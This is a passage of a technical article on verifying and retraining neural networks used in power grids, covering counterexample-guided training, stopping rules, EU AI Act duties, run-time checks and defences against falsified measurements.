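The penalty also sums violations across the grid instead of targeting the largest. In the treated 118-bus voltage network, more than 70 percent of the generator constraints had bounds below 0.5 percent of the generator's capacity, while one generator's bound was 10.83 percent. A loss that gave the largest violation more weight might lower that bound but raise the others somewhat.

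### Compared with adding counterexamples

A bound covers load patterns that no search has tried, and it can cover line flows and voltages as well as generator limits. In their enrichment experiment, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis searched only for violations of generator limits. Training against bounds also produces a network that the verifier can work with. A network retrained on counterexamples may be just as safe, but nobody can prove that it is if its bounds remain loose.

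Counterexamples are real errors, whereas a loose bound may make training correct a violation that no input can cause, reducing accuracy elsewhere. The loss of accuracy has been small so far. For the voltage networks, the score for how close the predicted cost is to the optimum fell from 97.8 to 95.8 percent on the 300-bus grid but rose from 97.4 to 98.8 percent on the 793-bus grid.

Bounds also work better for proxies than for security classifiers. A generator's limit is the same for every load pattern, so a developer can penalise any output that might exceed it. A classifier's correct label changes at the security boundary, so a penalty that simply discouraged label changes across a region would be wrong wherever the boundary passes through it. Verified counterexamples avoid this problem because each is labelled correctly for its side of the boundary.

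The published results don't establish which approach reduces real violations more. In 2023, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis compared enrichment only with a network trained on a fixed dataset, and they left combining it with their 2022 method to future work. Giraud and colleagues compared their treated networks only with their own untreated ones. The percentages from different papers can't be usefully compared because the starting points differ too much. For the 57-bus grid under the AC equations, with the same range of loads, the worst violation was 13 MW for the ordinary network in the 2022 paper and 1,280 MVA for the control in the 2023 paper. A mix-up of units might explain this, since 13 pu would be 1,300 MVA, but neither paper confirms it. A fair test would start from the same networks, allow the same computing time and measure the results with an exact search.

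*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) directly compares training against bounds with training on counterexamples in robotics. The networks are trained to stabilise systems such as a drone moving in two dimensions. The aim is to prove that the controller brings the drone back to rest from every starting state in as large a region as possible. On the hardest drone problem, the paper reports that training against bounds produced a proven region 164 times as large as training on counterexamples did, and that verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9.

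Part of the explanation is that correcting individual counterexamples does not tighten the bounds used later in verification. But bounds over the whole region were also extremely loose, so the method splits the region into smaller boxes during training and keeps splitting those where the proof is hardest. Its loss still includes a term for violations found by an ordinary search, so it combines the two approaches. The result may not carry over to large grids, because the 793-bus grid has 503 loads, far too many to split this way. Giraud and colleagues compute their training bounds over the full range of loads at once.

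Adding counterexamples can also produce a proven error bound. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) describes a general method that repeatedly finds the point where a model's error is largest, adds it to the training data and ends with a proven bound on the error. The proof depends on finding the true maximum each time, which becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows, so the method may work only for small problems. It would suit a classifier with four inputs better than a proxy with 99 loads.

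## When can the cycle of verifying and retraining stop?

The cycle can stop once verification shows that the latest network meets a requirement the operator set beforehand. The developer has to verify the network again after each retraining, because a proof holds for only one set of weights and retraining changes almost all of them. The network may never meet the requirement, and if it does, the proof applies only to the grid model and the range of inputs that the developer gave the verifier.

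### Why every round needs a new proof

The one-input grid from earlier is safe up to a loading of 0.70, and the search around 0.68 proved that the original network labels everything between 0.64 and 0.72 safe. Suppose that retraining on the counterexample at 0.71 moves the network's boundary from 0.73 to 0.705. The old proof no longer holds, because the retrained network labels loadings between 0.705 and 0.72 unsafe. This is an improvement, since those loadings are in fact unsafe.

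The retrained network labels 0.71 correctly but still mislabels inputs between 0.70 and 0.705. Retraining on another counterexample, at 0.703, would narrow this gap but not close it, because there are always more inputs between any two points.

Retraining on new counterexamples can also undo earlier corrections. *SoundnessBench* (2024) plants known errors in classifiers to test whether verification programs miss them, while also training the classifiers to resist ordinary attacks. Training on newly found attack points often made the classifiers fail on points from earlier rounds. The effect is probably weaker in normal retraining, where no planted errors work against the corrections, but it is a good reason to keep old counterexamples in the training data.

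### A learner and a checker

Control engineers call the cycle counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner trains a network on a finite set of points. A checker then searches the whole input region and returns either a proof or a counterexample. The learner adds any counterexample to its data for the next round.

Neural Lyapunov control uses this cycle to prove that a system is stable, for example that a motor will return a pendulum to its upright position after a push. The proof needs a Lyapunov function V, a kind of artificial energy that satisfies

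V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 for every other state x in the region,

where 0 is the rest state and V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. If V keeps falling and can't fall below zero, a system that stays in the region has to settle at rest. There is no general recipe for finding such a function, so a network learns one from samples.

Grande, Peruffo and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control*, train one network to produce the Lyapunov function V and another to control the system. They train until no sample violates the Lyapunov conditions, then test V on a grid of points. If this test finds no violation, they run dReal, a slower solver that checks the conditions over the whole region. If dReal finds no violation either, the cycle ends with a proof that the conditions hold at every state in the region, including states not sampled in training.

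The cycle can also run forever, as Grande and colleagues acknowledge. dReal never accepts a faulty V, but because it works to a small tolerance, it may return a point as a counterexample even though the point just satisfies the conditions. Retraining on that point corrects nothing. The problem is worst near the rest state, where V and V̇ are both almost zero, so they leave a small ball around it out of the check. The proof then guarantees that the system stays close to rest, which is slightly weaker than guaranteeing that it comes to rest.

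The solver also tends to return similar counterexamples in successive rounds. The training data then fill up with points from one small area, and the network fits that area better and the others worse. Grande and colleagues keep all the original samples and delete the oldest counterexamples once the dataset reaches a maximum size. This may let an old error return, but the cycle could not end until the checker no longer found it.

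*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) describes a checker that works on a mesh. When a borderline point fails, the checker can make the mesh finer around it instead of sending the point back to the learner.

### Does the cycle have to end?

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) studied mathematically when the cycle can stop in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. They assume that each round removes every counterexample found so far.

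| Model and permitted inputs | Counterexample returned | Does the cycle always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded region with flat sides | The worst one | Yes |
| Single ReLU neuron, box | The worst one | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded region | The worst one | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded region | The worst one | No |
| Any model | Any one | No |

A linear model's worst counterexample is always at one of the region's finitely many corners, but a neural network's can be anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change.

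Their example for the last row is very simple. It can describe an operator who holds a reserve θ to cover any shortfall x between 0 and 1, so that θ − x must never be negative. In each round, the learner picks the smallest reserve that covers all the shortfalls found so far. Suppose that the checker returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and in round N

x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

Each of these is a real counterexample, because it exceeds the current reserve. But the reserve never reaches 1/2, and it needs to be 1. A checker that returned the worst case would give x = 1 in the first round, and the cycle would end.

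In practice, using arbitrary counterexamples did no harm. When Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for reading digits and for aircraft control, the repair usually finished sooner if the verifier stopped at the first counterexample instead of searching for the worst one. It often took more rounds, but each round was shorter. On the digit network, running a fast attack first and the verifier only when the attack failed saved further time. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses the same sequence.

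The assumption that retraining removes every known counterexample is strong for power grids, because the AC classifier for the 162-bus grid still mislabels 8.7 percent of the points it trained on.

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, gives conditions under which a similar cycle does end. His checker tests a condition h(x) ≤ 0 on a fixed set of points and uses a limit L on how steeply h can change. If no input is farther than τ from one of the points, it is enough that

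h(xᵢ) ≤ −L·τ at every point xᵢ.

Between the points, h can't rise far enough to become positive. If the learner always meets a sufficient margin at every point it has received, each failed check must return a new point, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of points. That limit can be very large. A half-percent lattice for the 14-bus classifier has 1.6 billion points.

Preciado also shows how the cycle can stall on a network that is already correct. Suppose the checker requires a margin of 0.005 at each point, but the training loss drops to zero once the margin reaches 0.003. A network with a margin of 0.004 everywhere meets the condition but fails every check. The checker keeps returning points, but the loss on them is zero, so the weights don't change. The developer can avoid this by training for a larger margin than the checker requires, or by using a finer grid. In Preciado's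 matched experiments, though, tying the training margin to the checker's did not produce more certificates.

The published successes are mostly on small problems. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) reports that reaching a verified safety certificate for a pendulum took an average of 1,563 training iterations when the learner received points from the regions where the certificate failed, and 1,934 when it received random points. The number also varied much more between runs with random points.

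### A cycle that ends with an error bound

For a network that predicts a number, the cycle can aim to limit the network's largest error. Alberto Bemporad's *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (January 2026) adds the point of largest error to the training data in each round, as described earlier. Bemporad trains the model to minimize its largest error on the current samples. The cycle stops when the largest error over the whole input region falls below a chosen threshold or the budget runs out.

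The largest error doesn't fall in every round, so the procedure keeps the model whose largest error is lowest. That value bounds the model's error across the whole region.

In the test closest to an OPF proxy, a network with four inputs imitates a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every time step. Bemporad started with 1,000 samples and added 1,000 more, one per round, which took 37 minutes. The largest error was 0.065. The same network trained on 100,000 random samples had a largest error of 0.399, and training it to minimise the largest error on those samples instead of the average only lowered this to 0.398. Changing the loss made almost no difference, so the improvement came from where the added points were. The controller may change its output by at most 0.5 per step, so an error of 0.399 would be a serious fault.

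The guarantee depends on the search for the largest error. Bemporad proves that his search comes within any chosen tolerance of the true maximum after enough steps. The number of steps depends on how steep the model and the function it imitates are, however, and he stopped each search after at most 2,000 evaluations. An even grid of 2,000 points in four dimensions has fewer than seven values per input. His search does better than such a grid because it concentrates its evaluations where the error looks large, but it is still safer to read 0.065 as the largest error found by a thorough search than as the true maximum. None of Bemporad's examples is a power grid. For a DC proxy, a completed MILP could find the true maximum.

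### Three stopping rules

A developer of a security classifier could stop when no sample has a counterexample within ε, which is the easiest rule to apply but also the weakest. With four inputs and an ε of 1 percent, the boxes around 8,500 training samples cover at most 0.14 percent of the input space. At an ε of 10 percent they could cover all of it, but the search returns only one input per box, so if the label change it finds is correct, it may miss an error elsewhere in that box. With 17 inputs and the same ε, even a million boxes would cover only about a millionth of the space. If the search runs out of time on a sample, the developer can't count that sample as having no counterexample.

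For an OPF proxy, the natural rule is to stop when the worst-case violation across all permitted load patterns is smaller than the operating margin, the distance the operator keeps from the real limit. A certified bound below the margin is enough, even if it is loose. If the bound is above the margin, as the voltage bound for the 793-bus grid is, the developer can't tell whether the network's worst violation is too large or the verifier's bound is too loose.

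The remaining option is to accept that the network has errors and prove which regions are free of them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) does this for controllers. Small counterexamples can remain after training, so the method shrinks the region being verified until it excludes them. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine proposes collecting boxes of inputs within which a security classifier's label provably can't change. The operator would use the network inside these boxes and the conventional calculation everywhere else.

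A constant label is useful only if it is correct. Under the DC equations, this is easy to check for a box labelled safe. The flow on each line after each outage is a linear function of the inputs, so its highest value in the box is the sum of the highest contributions from each input. If no flow exceeds its limit and the label can't change, "safe" is correct for every state in the box. This check doesn't work for the AC equations because they are nonlinear.

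A classifier's developer can also end the cycle by raising the threshold for "safe". Bemporad describes the idea for simplified constraints. The developer finds the largest lead that "safe" has in any unsafe state, then accepts a "safe" label only when its lead exceeds that amount. In the one-input network, "safe" leads by less than 0.03 at every unsafe loading, so requiring a lead of 0.03 moves the boundary from 0.73 to 0.70. In a larger network, a single false "safe" with a big lead would raise the threshold enough to turn many correct "safe" labels into false alarms, so the step makes most sense after retraining has removed the worst errors.

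The operator has to choose the threshold, because a developer can measure how far a line might exceed its rating, but the operator knows how long the line can withstand it and what a blackout would cost. The magazine's limit of 1 percent is only an example. The operator should set the threshold before the first round, since afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the network has achieved. Bemporad suggests the same order for controllers, with the system first designed to tolerate a certain error and the network then checked to confirm that its error stays below that limit.

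### What a finished proof still assumes

The proof covers only the inputs in the region searched. If that region limits loads to between 60 and 100 percent of their maximum, the proof does not apply when a load reaches 103 percent on the hottest day of the year.

The perturbation measure also matters. A box with an ε of 1 percent covers small, simultaneous changes to all inputs, but it excludes the sudden loss of a 500 MW wind farm, which changes one input by up to its full range.

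The verification program must also be correct, and *SoundnessBench* tests for this. Preciado rounds every calculation in the unfavourable direction so that small numerical errors can't produce a false proof.

The largest assumption is usually the grid model. Suppose an engineer could show that the AC flow on the town's surviving line never differs from the DC flow by more than 3 MW. A proof that the DC flow stays below 97 MW would then hold for the AC model as well, while a proof that it stays below 100 MW would not. Preciado derives a condition of this kind for his certificates. A proof with margin η carries over from the model to the real system if

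η > μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁,

where δ₀ is the largest difference between the model and the real system, δ₁ is the largest difference between their slopes, and μ₁ and b depend on the certificate. Both differences must be limits for the whole region. A good fit to measured data does not provide them.

### One outage or one new generator

Most neural networks in this field learn from a grid with a fixed set of lines. The N-1 check covers outages, but it starts with every line in service. Once a line is out, the remaining grid has to withstand the next outage.

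In the town, both lines are normally available and A can safely produce up to 100 MW. If one line is out for maintenance, losing the other would cut A off completely, so A's secure output falls to whatever B can replace at once. A classifier whose only inputs are the load and A's output still labels 99 MW safe, as proved. The proof is mathematically sound, but it describes the grid with both lines available.

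A new generator has a similar effect. Suppose a solar farm opens next to A and sends 40 MW over the same two lines. With A at 80 MW, the lines carry 120 MW, and losing one would overload the other. The classifier has no input for the solar farm, so it labels the state safe. The developer has to add an input, label new samples, retrain and verify from the beginning. Even a hot day can make correct labels wrong, because heat lowers the lines' ratings.

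An operator could prepare networks for likely outages in advance. If up to two of 24 lines can be out at once, there are 301 versions of the grid. Each search would take five minutes if it needed roughly as long as the DC proxies did on a laptop, so verifying one network per version would take 25 hours, not counting any retraining. Alternatively, a single network could receive the status of every line as an input, but the proof would have to cover all 301 versions and would be much harder to complete.

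### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 15 requires such systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A state that the grid reaches by itself is not an attack, but the article also requires resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and does not require a formal proof.

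Whether a network counts as a safety component depends on its job. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation that doesn't affect safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A security classifier that operators rely on to prevent blackouts would probably qualify. An OPF proxy would probably qualify if its settings went straight to the generators, but probably not if it only gave a conventional solver a starting point.

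The duty does not apply yet. The same regulation postponed it, partly because the technical standards for complying with it are late. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the date for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new date for sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15.

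## Can other protections replace retraining?

Other protections can replace retraining where wrong answers are easy to recognise. For example, a computer can check almost instantly whether the voltages predicted by a power-flow surrogate satisfy the power-flow equations. A "safe" label is much harder to check because doing so requires the many outage calculations the classifier is meant to avoid. Most alternatives also sacrifice some of the network's speed, and some protect only against attackers.

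### Training on attacks found by gradient search

The best-known alternative replaces the exact search for adversarial examples with a faster one that uses the network's gradients. Tian, Wang and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition* (2022) on a network that sorts electrical recordings into 17 classes, such as sags, flicker and normal signals. Each recording has 640 values, so the network has far more inputs than any classifier that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis verified.

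The attack treats the network as linear around the recording. For every other class, it calculates f′, the amount by which that class's score trails the current one, and w′, the slope of this gap. The class with the smallest |f′|/‖w′‖ has the nearest boundary, and the attack moves the recording towards it by

r = (|f′| / ‖w′‖²) · w′.

The attack alters a recording repeatedly until the label changes. On average, it changed a recording by 0.5 percent of its size and took 0.22 seconds. It succeeded 98 percent of the time. The exact search took about as long, 0.3 seconds, on a sparse network with only four inputs.

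Tian and colleagues then trained the network further on a mixture of original and altered recordings.

| | Original network | After 1 more epoch | After 10 more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test recordings | 98.5% | 91.1% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked test recordings | 2.1% | 90.1% | 93.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary recordings fell sharply, unlike the retrained 9-bus classifier's. After ten epochs, the network makes fewer errors overall only if an attacker has altered more than about 14 percent of the recordings. The results also varied by 5 to 11 percentage points between training runs.

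The gain under attack is probably smaller than it looks. The attacked test recordings were made to fool the original network, so the 93.3 percent only shows that the new network resists those attacks. When Tian and colleagues measured robustness with the same attack method during the extra training, the change needed to fool the network had tripled after three epochs, but three times 0.5 percent is still very small.

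Because the attack is a local search, failing to find a bad input doesn't prove that none exists, but the attack works on networks too large for an exact search.

### Checking each answer

An operator can instead leave the network as it is and check every answer. Suppose the check takes a share c of the conventional calculation's time, and a share p of the answers fail it and go to the conventional solver. Ignoring the network's own running time, the whole process is faster than the solver by a factor of

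1 / (c + p).

If the check takes 1 percent of the solver's time and every answer passes, the process can be at most 100 times faster than the solver alone. If 5 percent of the answers fail and the solver has to redo them, that limit drops to about 17. Retraining that cuts the failures to 1 percent would raise it to 50. With a complete check in place, retraining therefore speeds up the process but does not make it safer.

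For an OPF proxy, the repair that takes the least computation is to clamp the generator settings and run a power flow to see the effect on the rest of the grid. The power flow removes most of the proxy's speed advantage, although Giraud and colleagues' proxies that need this step are still at least 40 times faster than the solver. It ensures that the plan supplies every load in full. It also shows when a line is overloaded but doesn't fix the overload, so the operator still needs a fallback.

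Checking a power-flow surrogate is much easier. The computer puts the predicted voltages into the power-flow equations and compares the resulting injections with the specified ones, without iterating. This check would probably have caught most of the bad predictions Parker found. It can miss a prediction that satisfies the equations but describes a different solution from the one the grid is in.

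Checking a security classifier's label requires the full conventional calculation, so checking every label would leave no speed gain. An operator could check only the "safe" labels, which would catch every dangerous error. On the 14-bus test set, the network labelled 12 of 1,500 points safe, so this would be up to 125 times faster than checking everything. The 162-bus AC classifier labelled 21 percent of its test points safe, which limits the speedup to less than five times. In normal operation most scenarios are safe, so the gain would almost disappear.

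### Giving the solver a head start

A proxy's prediction can also be the starting point for a conventional solver. The solver enforces the grid limits, so a bad prediction slows the solver down but does not lead to an unsafe plan. Kyri Baker's *Learning Warm-Start Points for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019) reported that learned starting points made the solver converge faster than two common alternatives. Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that the gain is small or absent unless the network predicts much more than the generator settings and voltages.

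The reason is that the usual solvers use interior-point methods, which add a penalty that grows without bound as a quantity approaches its limit, then weaken the penalty step by step. The cheapest plan usually lies exactly on some of the limits. In the town with N-1 security, for example, A runs at its limit of 100 MW. An accurate prediction therefore starts the solver where the penalty is steepest. The solver also keeps a multiplier for each limit, which measures how much the cost would fall if the limit were one unit looser. For A's limit, this is 30 dollars per megawatt-hour.

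Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose (2026), in *WARP*, measured how the starting point affects the number of iterations a solver needs on a 118-bus grid. The solver averaged 22.6 iterations from its default starting point, 23.7 from the exact optimal settings and voltages without multipliers, and 3.3 when it also had the exact multipliers and penalty weight. A network trained to predict all of these reduced the number to 5.4, while the same design trained only on settings and voltages reduced it to 21.1. Suri and colleagues work for a company and were testing their own method on 50 cases from one grid, but the results from exact starting values don't depend on their network.

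On larger grids, the possible gain looks smaller. Taheri and Molzahn (2026), in *Not All Warm Starts Help*, restarted a solver from its own finished solution on 18 grids of up to 30,000 buses. Even with every setting, voltage and multiplier exact, the median saving in solving time was 47.6 percent, which is less than a twofold speedup. They also tested 14 combinations that supplied multipliers but only some of the settings and voltages. Twelve of these usually slowed the solver down, and with several it repeatedly ran out of iterations on larger grids. The 40-fold gain reported for a network that corrects a DC solution is much larger, so its final calculation may be simpler than a full optimisation, or its baseline may be slower.

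### Networks that satisfy the limits by design

Another approach builds the repair into the network, so that training takes it into account. In the method of Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), in *DC3*, the network predicts only some of the quantities, and the power-flow equations determine the rest. A correction then moves the predicted quantities z step by step in the direction that reduces the breaches of limits fastest:

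z ← z − γ · (slope of the sum of squared breaches),

where γ sets the step size. After each step, the other quantities change to keep the power-flow equations satisfied.

Suppose the town's load is 240 MW, outages don't matter, and the network assigns 215 MW to A, so the power balance gives B 25 MW. A is 15 MW over its limit, so the slope of the squared breach is 30, and with γ = 0.1 the first step lowers A's output by 3 MW and raises B's by the same amount. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining breach. After five steps, the number Donti and colleagues used for AC-OPF, A is still 4.9 MW over its limit. The correction therefore works best when the network's first answer is close.

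On a 57-bus grid, the AC-OPF solver took 0.949 seconds, an ordinary network 0.001 seconds and DC3 0.089 seconds. The ordinary network was thus almost a thousand times faster than the solver, and DC3 about 11 times faster. These times assume that the networks run on a graphics processor and that each of the solver's 100 test cases has its own ordinary processor. On an ordinary processor, DC3 took 0.906 seconds, only slightly less than the solver. In 97 of the 100 cases, DC3's plans cost on average only 0.22 percent more than the optimum. In the other three, they cost up to 5.5 percent less than the optimum, which is possible only because they slightly breached some constraints.

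More recent designs aim for stricter guarantees. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) describes one called FRM-Net, whose last layer moves the prediction to the closest point that satisfies every constraint. Finding that point means solving an optimisation problem, which takes up some of the time the network was supposed to save.

*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) avoids this by drawing a line from the prediction to a plan that is known to be valid and searching along it:

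repaired plan = valid plan + κ · (prediction − valid plan), with κ between 0 and 1.

If the valid plan for the town is 170 MW from A and 70 MW from B, κ = 0.5 gives A 192.5 MW, which is allowed, and κ = 0.75 gives 203.75 MW, which isn't. Repeated halving leads to κ = 0.667 and 200 MW. This happens to be the cheapest plan for the town, but on a large grid the line will usually meet the edge of the permitted region at a more expensive plan. The method also needs a valid plan to start from, and the paper simplifies the power-flow equations to obtain one quickly.

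A plan that satisfies every limit can still be needlessly expensive. With a load of 150 MW and N-1 security, the town could leave A idle and take everything from B, which breaks no limit but costs 7,500 dollars an hour instead of 4,500. On an artificial optimisation problem with 100 variables, Donti and colleagues' method satisfied all the constraints but was on average 10.6 percent worse than the optimum. One remedy is a second network that predicts a guaranteed lower bound on the cost, which would show the operator how much a plan might be overspending. Taheri and Molzahn mention methods of this kind.

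A plan can also satisfy the wrong limits. If the layer doesn't include outages, it will accept 150 MW from A, which isn't N-1 secure.

None of these layers helps a security classifier, because its only possible outputs, "safe" and "unsafe", are both valid, so there is no breach to correct. Whether the label is right depends on the grid, and a layer would have to run the conventional calculation to check it.

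### A state estimator trained only on clean data

The most direct evidence that training doesn't need adversarial examples comes from state estimation, which means working out the grid's voltages from measurements. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 14,822 clean snapshots of a 118-bus grid to estimate voltages and angles from the measured power at every bus. The loss penalizes both errors in these estimates and violations of the power-flow equations.

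The new element is that training also adjusts the balance between the parts of the loss. For each part Lₘ it learns a number sₘ and minimises

Σₘ (½ e^(−2sₘ) Lₘ + sₘ).

Raising sₘ gives that part less weight but adds sₘ to the total, so training can't simply drop a part that is hard to reduce. An extra penalty applies if the physics parts together get less weight than the others.

In the tests, a simulated attacker falsified the measurements in one area of the grid, by up to 75 percent per bus in the basic version. The false data obeyed the AC equations closely enough to pass the usual check for bad measurements. In the stricter version, the small mismatches in the data also had to resemble those in the clean data. The table shows the average voltage and angle errors relative to the grid's true state, with fixed and with learned weights.

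| Attacked area | Basic attack: fixed / learned | Stricter attack: fixed / learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 buses | 0.0047 / 0.0027 | 0.0177 / 0.0105 |
| 12 buses | 0.0081 / 0.0068 | 0.0194 / 0.0060 |
| 10 buses | 0.0064 / 0.0025 | 0.0158 / 0.0038 |

Learned weights reduced the error in all six test sets, by 55 percent overall, without any attacked examples in the training data. However, these figures are averages over all 118 buses, and the errors in the attacked area could be several times larger. The attacks also aimed to move the false state as far as possible from the true one while passing the data check, rather than to find inputs that this particular network handles badly, as a gradient attack or an exact search would. Falas and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained network for comparison, so their result shows that an estimator can become more robust without such training,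 but not whether the training would improve it further.

The network may also be less accurate during genuine sudden changes in the grid. The false measurements describe a grid state that could almost exist, and they are the network's only input. It can stay close to the true state only by discounting inputs that look unlike its training data. If the loads in one area really did change by 75 percent, discounting those inputs would make its estimate wrong. Falas and colleagues tested attacks but not sudden real changes, so their results would not reveal such a weakness.

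### Verifying each decision

Instead of proving that a network is reliable everywhere, an operator can verify it only around the plan they are about to use. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, did this on a 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid. Their network predicts whether the generators will stay in step after a fault. It estimates the stability index

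100 · (360° − δ) / (360° + δ),

where δ is the largest angle that opens up between any two generators during the disturbance. The index has to be positive, and a higher value means a more stable grid.

An optimisation program finds the cheapest plan whose predicted index is above a threshold λ. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then tests whether a second neural network, a classifier, gives the same label to every state that differs from the plan by up to 20 percent in renewable output, 8 percent in other generation and 10 percent in load. If the verifier finds a state with a different label, the program raises λ and plans again.

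The first plan cost 19,035.6 dollars and had a predicted index of 61.3. When Su and Zhao simulated several hundred nearby states, two were unstable. After seven rounds, the procedure produced a plan that the verifier accepted, with an index of 63.3. This plan moved 25.5 MW from one generator to another and cost 22.2 dollars more, about 0.1 percent.

Each verification took 0.196 seconds on average, fast enough for routine use. But most plans would need some adjustment. For 63.4 percent of 1,000 random states, a quick attack found a change of at most 5 percent that gave the state a different label. Some of these label changes are probably correct, but Su and Zhao did not simulate the altered states to check.

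The certificate guarantees that the network's label stays constant, but that label can be wrong. Su and Zhao also simulated many states around the final plan and found them all stable, but such samples can miss a small unstable region. The added margin was two index points, and the network's average error is 1.9, so the margin may not be enough where the network is less accurate than usual. Retraining would address that weakness, and per-decision verification catches fragile plans that retraining has missed, so the two work well together.

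### Changing the network before an attacker learns it

An attacker who knows a network exactly can usually evade it. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) tested this on networks that detect falsified measurements in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*. They trained some detectors on adversarial examples, then let an attacker who knew the trained network design new false data. The detectors caught none of the new data on any of the three test grids.

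Their own defence keeps changing the detector that an attacker must fool. The operator makes ten copies of a detector, alters the weights of each at random by up to 10 percent, and retrains the copies on different data. The ten networks vote on every set of measurements, and the operator regularly replaces them all. On a 14-bus grid, this caught 94.2 percent of the attacks when six of the ten copies were also trained on adversarial examples.

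The operator can also use devices on some of the lines to change their reactance, which shifts the power flows and makes the attacker's model of the grid out of date. With both measures, Chen and colleagues detected over 99 percent of the attacks and needed adversarial training for only one of the ten networks. Preparing the networks took 26 minutes, and the less economical power flows raised generation costs by 0.1 percent. Changing the reactance alone could also detect over 99 percent of the attacks, but only with larger changes that raised generation costs by 1.6 percent.

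The comparison with ordinary adversarial training favours the moving defence, because the attacker it faced knew only the old network and the old line settings. The defence is meant to keep the attacker's knowledge out of date, but this works only if the operator changes the settings again before the attacker can learn the current ones. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that changes every few hours are enough.

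The method also includes retraining, so it is hardly a replacement for it. It offers little protection against errors that occur without an attacker. Ordinary conditions, such as a cold evening, can cause these errors even if nobody knows the network's weights. Randomly changing the weights may move the errors to other inputs without removing them, although a vote among ten networks could correct some.

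### Where a check is enough

Researchers disagree about retraining partly because they work on different tasks. Tian et al., Falas et al., and Chen et al. all study falsified or altered measurements. False measurements could still mislead a state estimator retrained on verified counterexamples, so protecting the measurements and changing the detectors are better first steps, with retraining as one of several protections.

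A run-time check should be enough for most uses of a power-flow surrogate, since both the check and the fallback, an ordinary power flow, are quick. Retraining is worthwhile there only if too many predictions fail the check.

An OPF proxy needs both retraining and a check on its output. A check can stop a plan that breaks a limit, but the operator then has to wait for a conventional solver, and the proxy may fail when there is the least time to wait. Retraining makes these failures rarer. If a proxy sends its settings straight to the generators with no time for a fallback, a check alone isn't enough, and the developer would have to prove beforehand that the worst violation is tolerable.

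The case for retraining is strongest for security classifiers that screen large numbers of mostly safe scenarios. Checking every "safe" label would take almost as long as not using the network, no repair layer applies, and certifying that a label is constant doesn't establish that it is right. Raising the threshold for "safe" would cause more false alarms. It is therefore hard to avoid correcting the decision boundary, whether with verified counterexamples or other well-placed training points.
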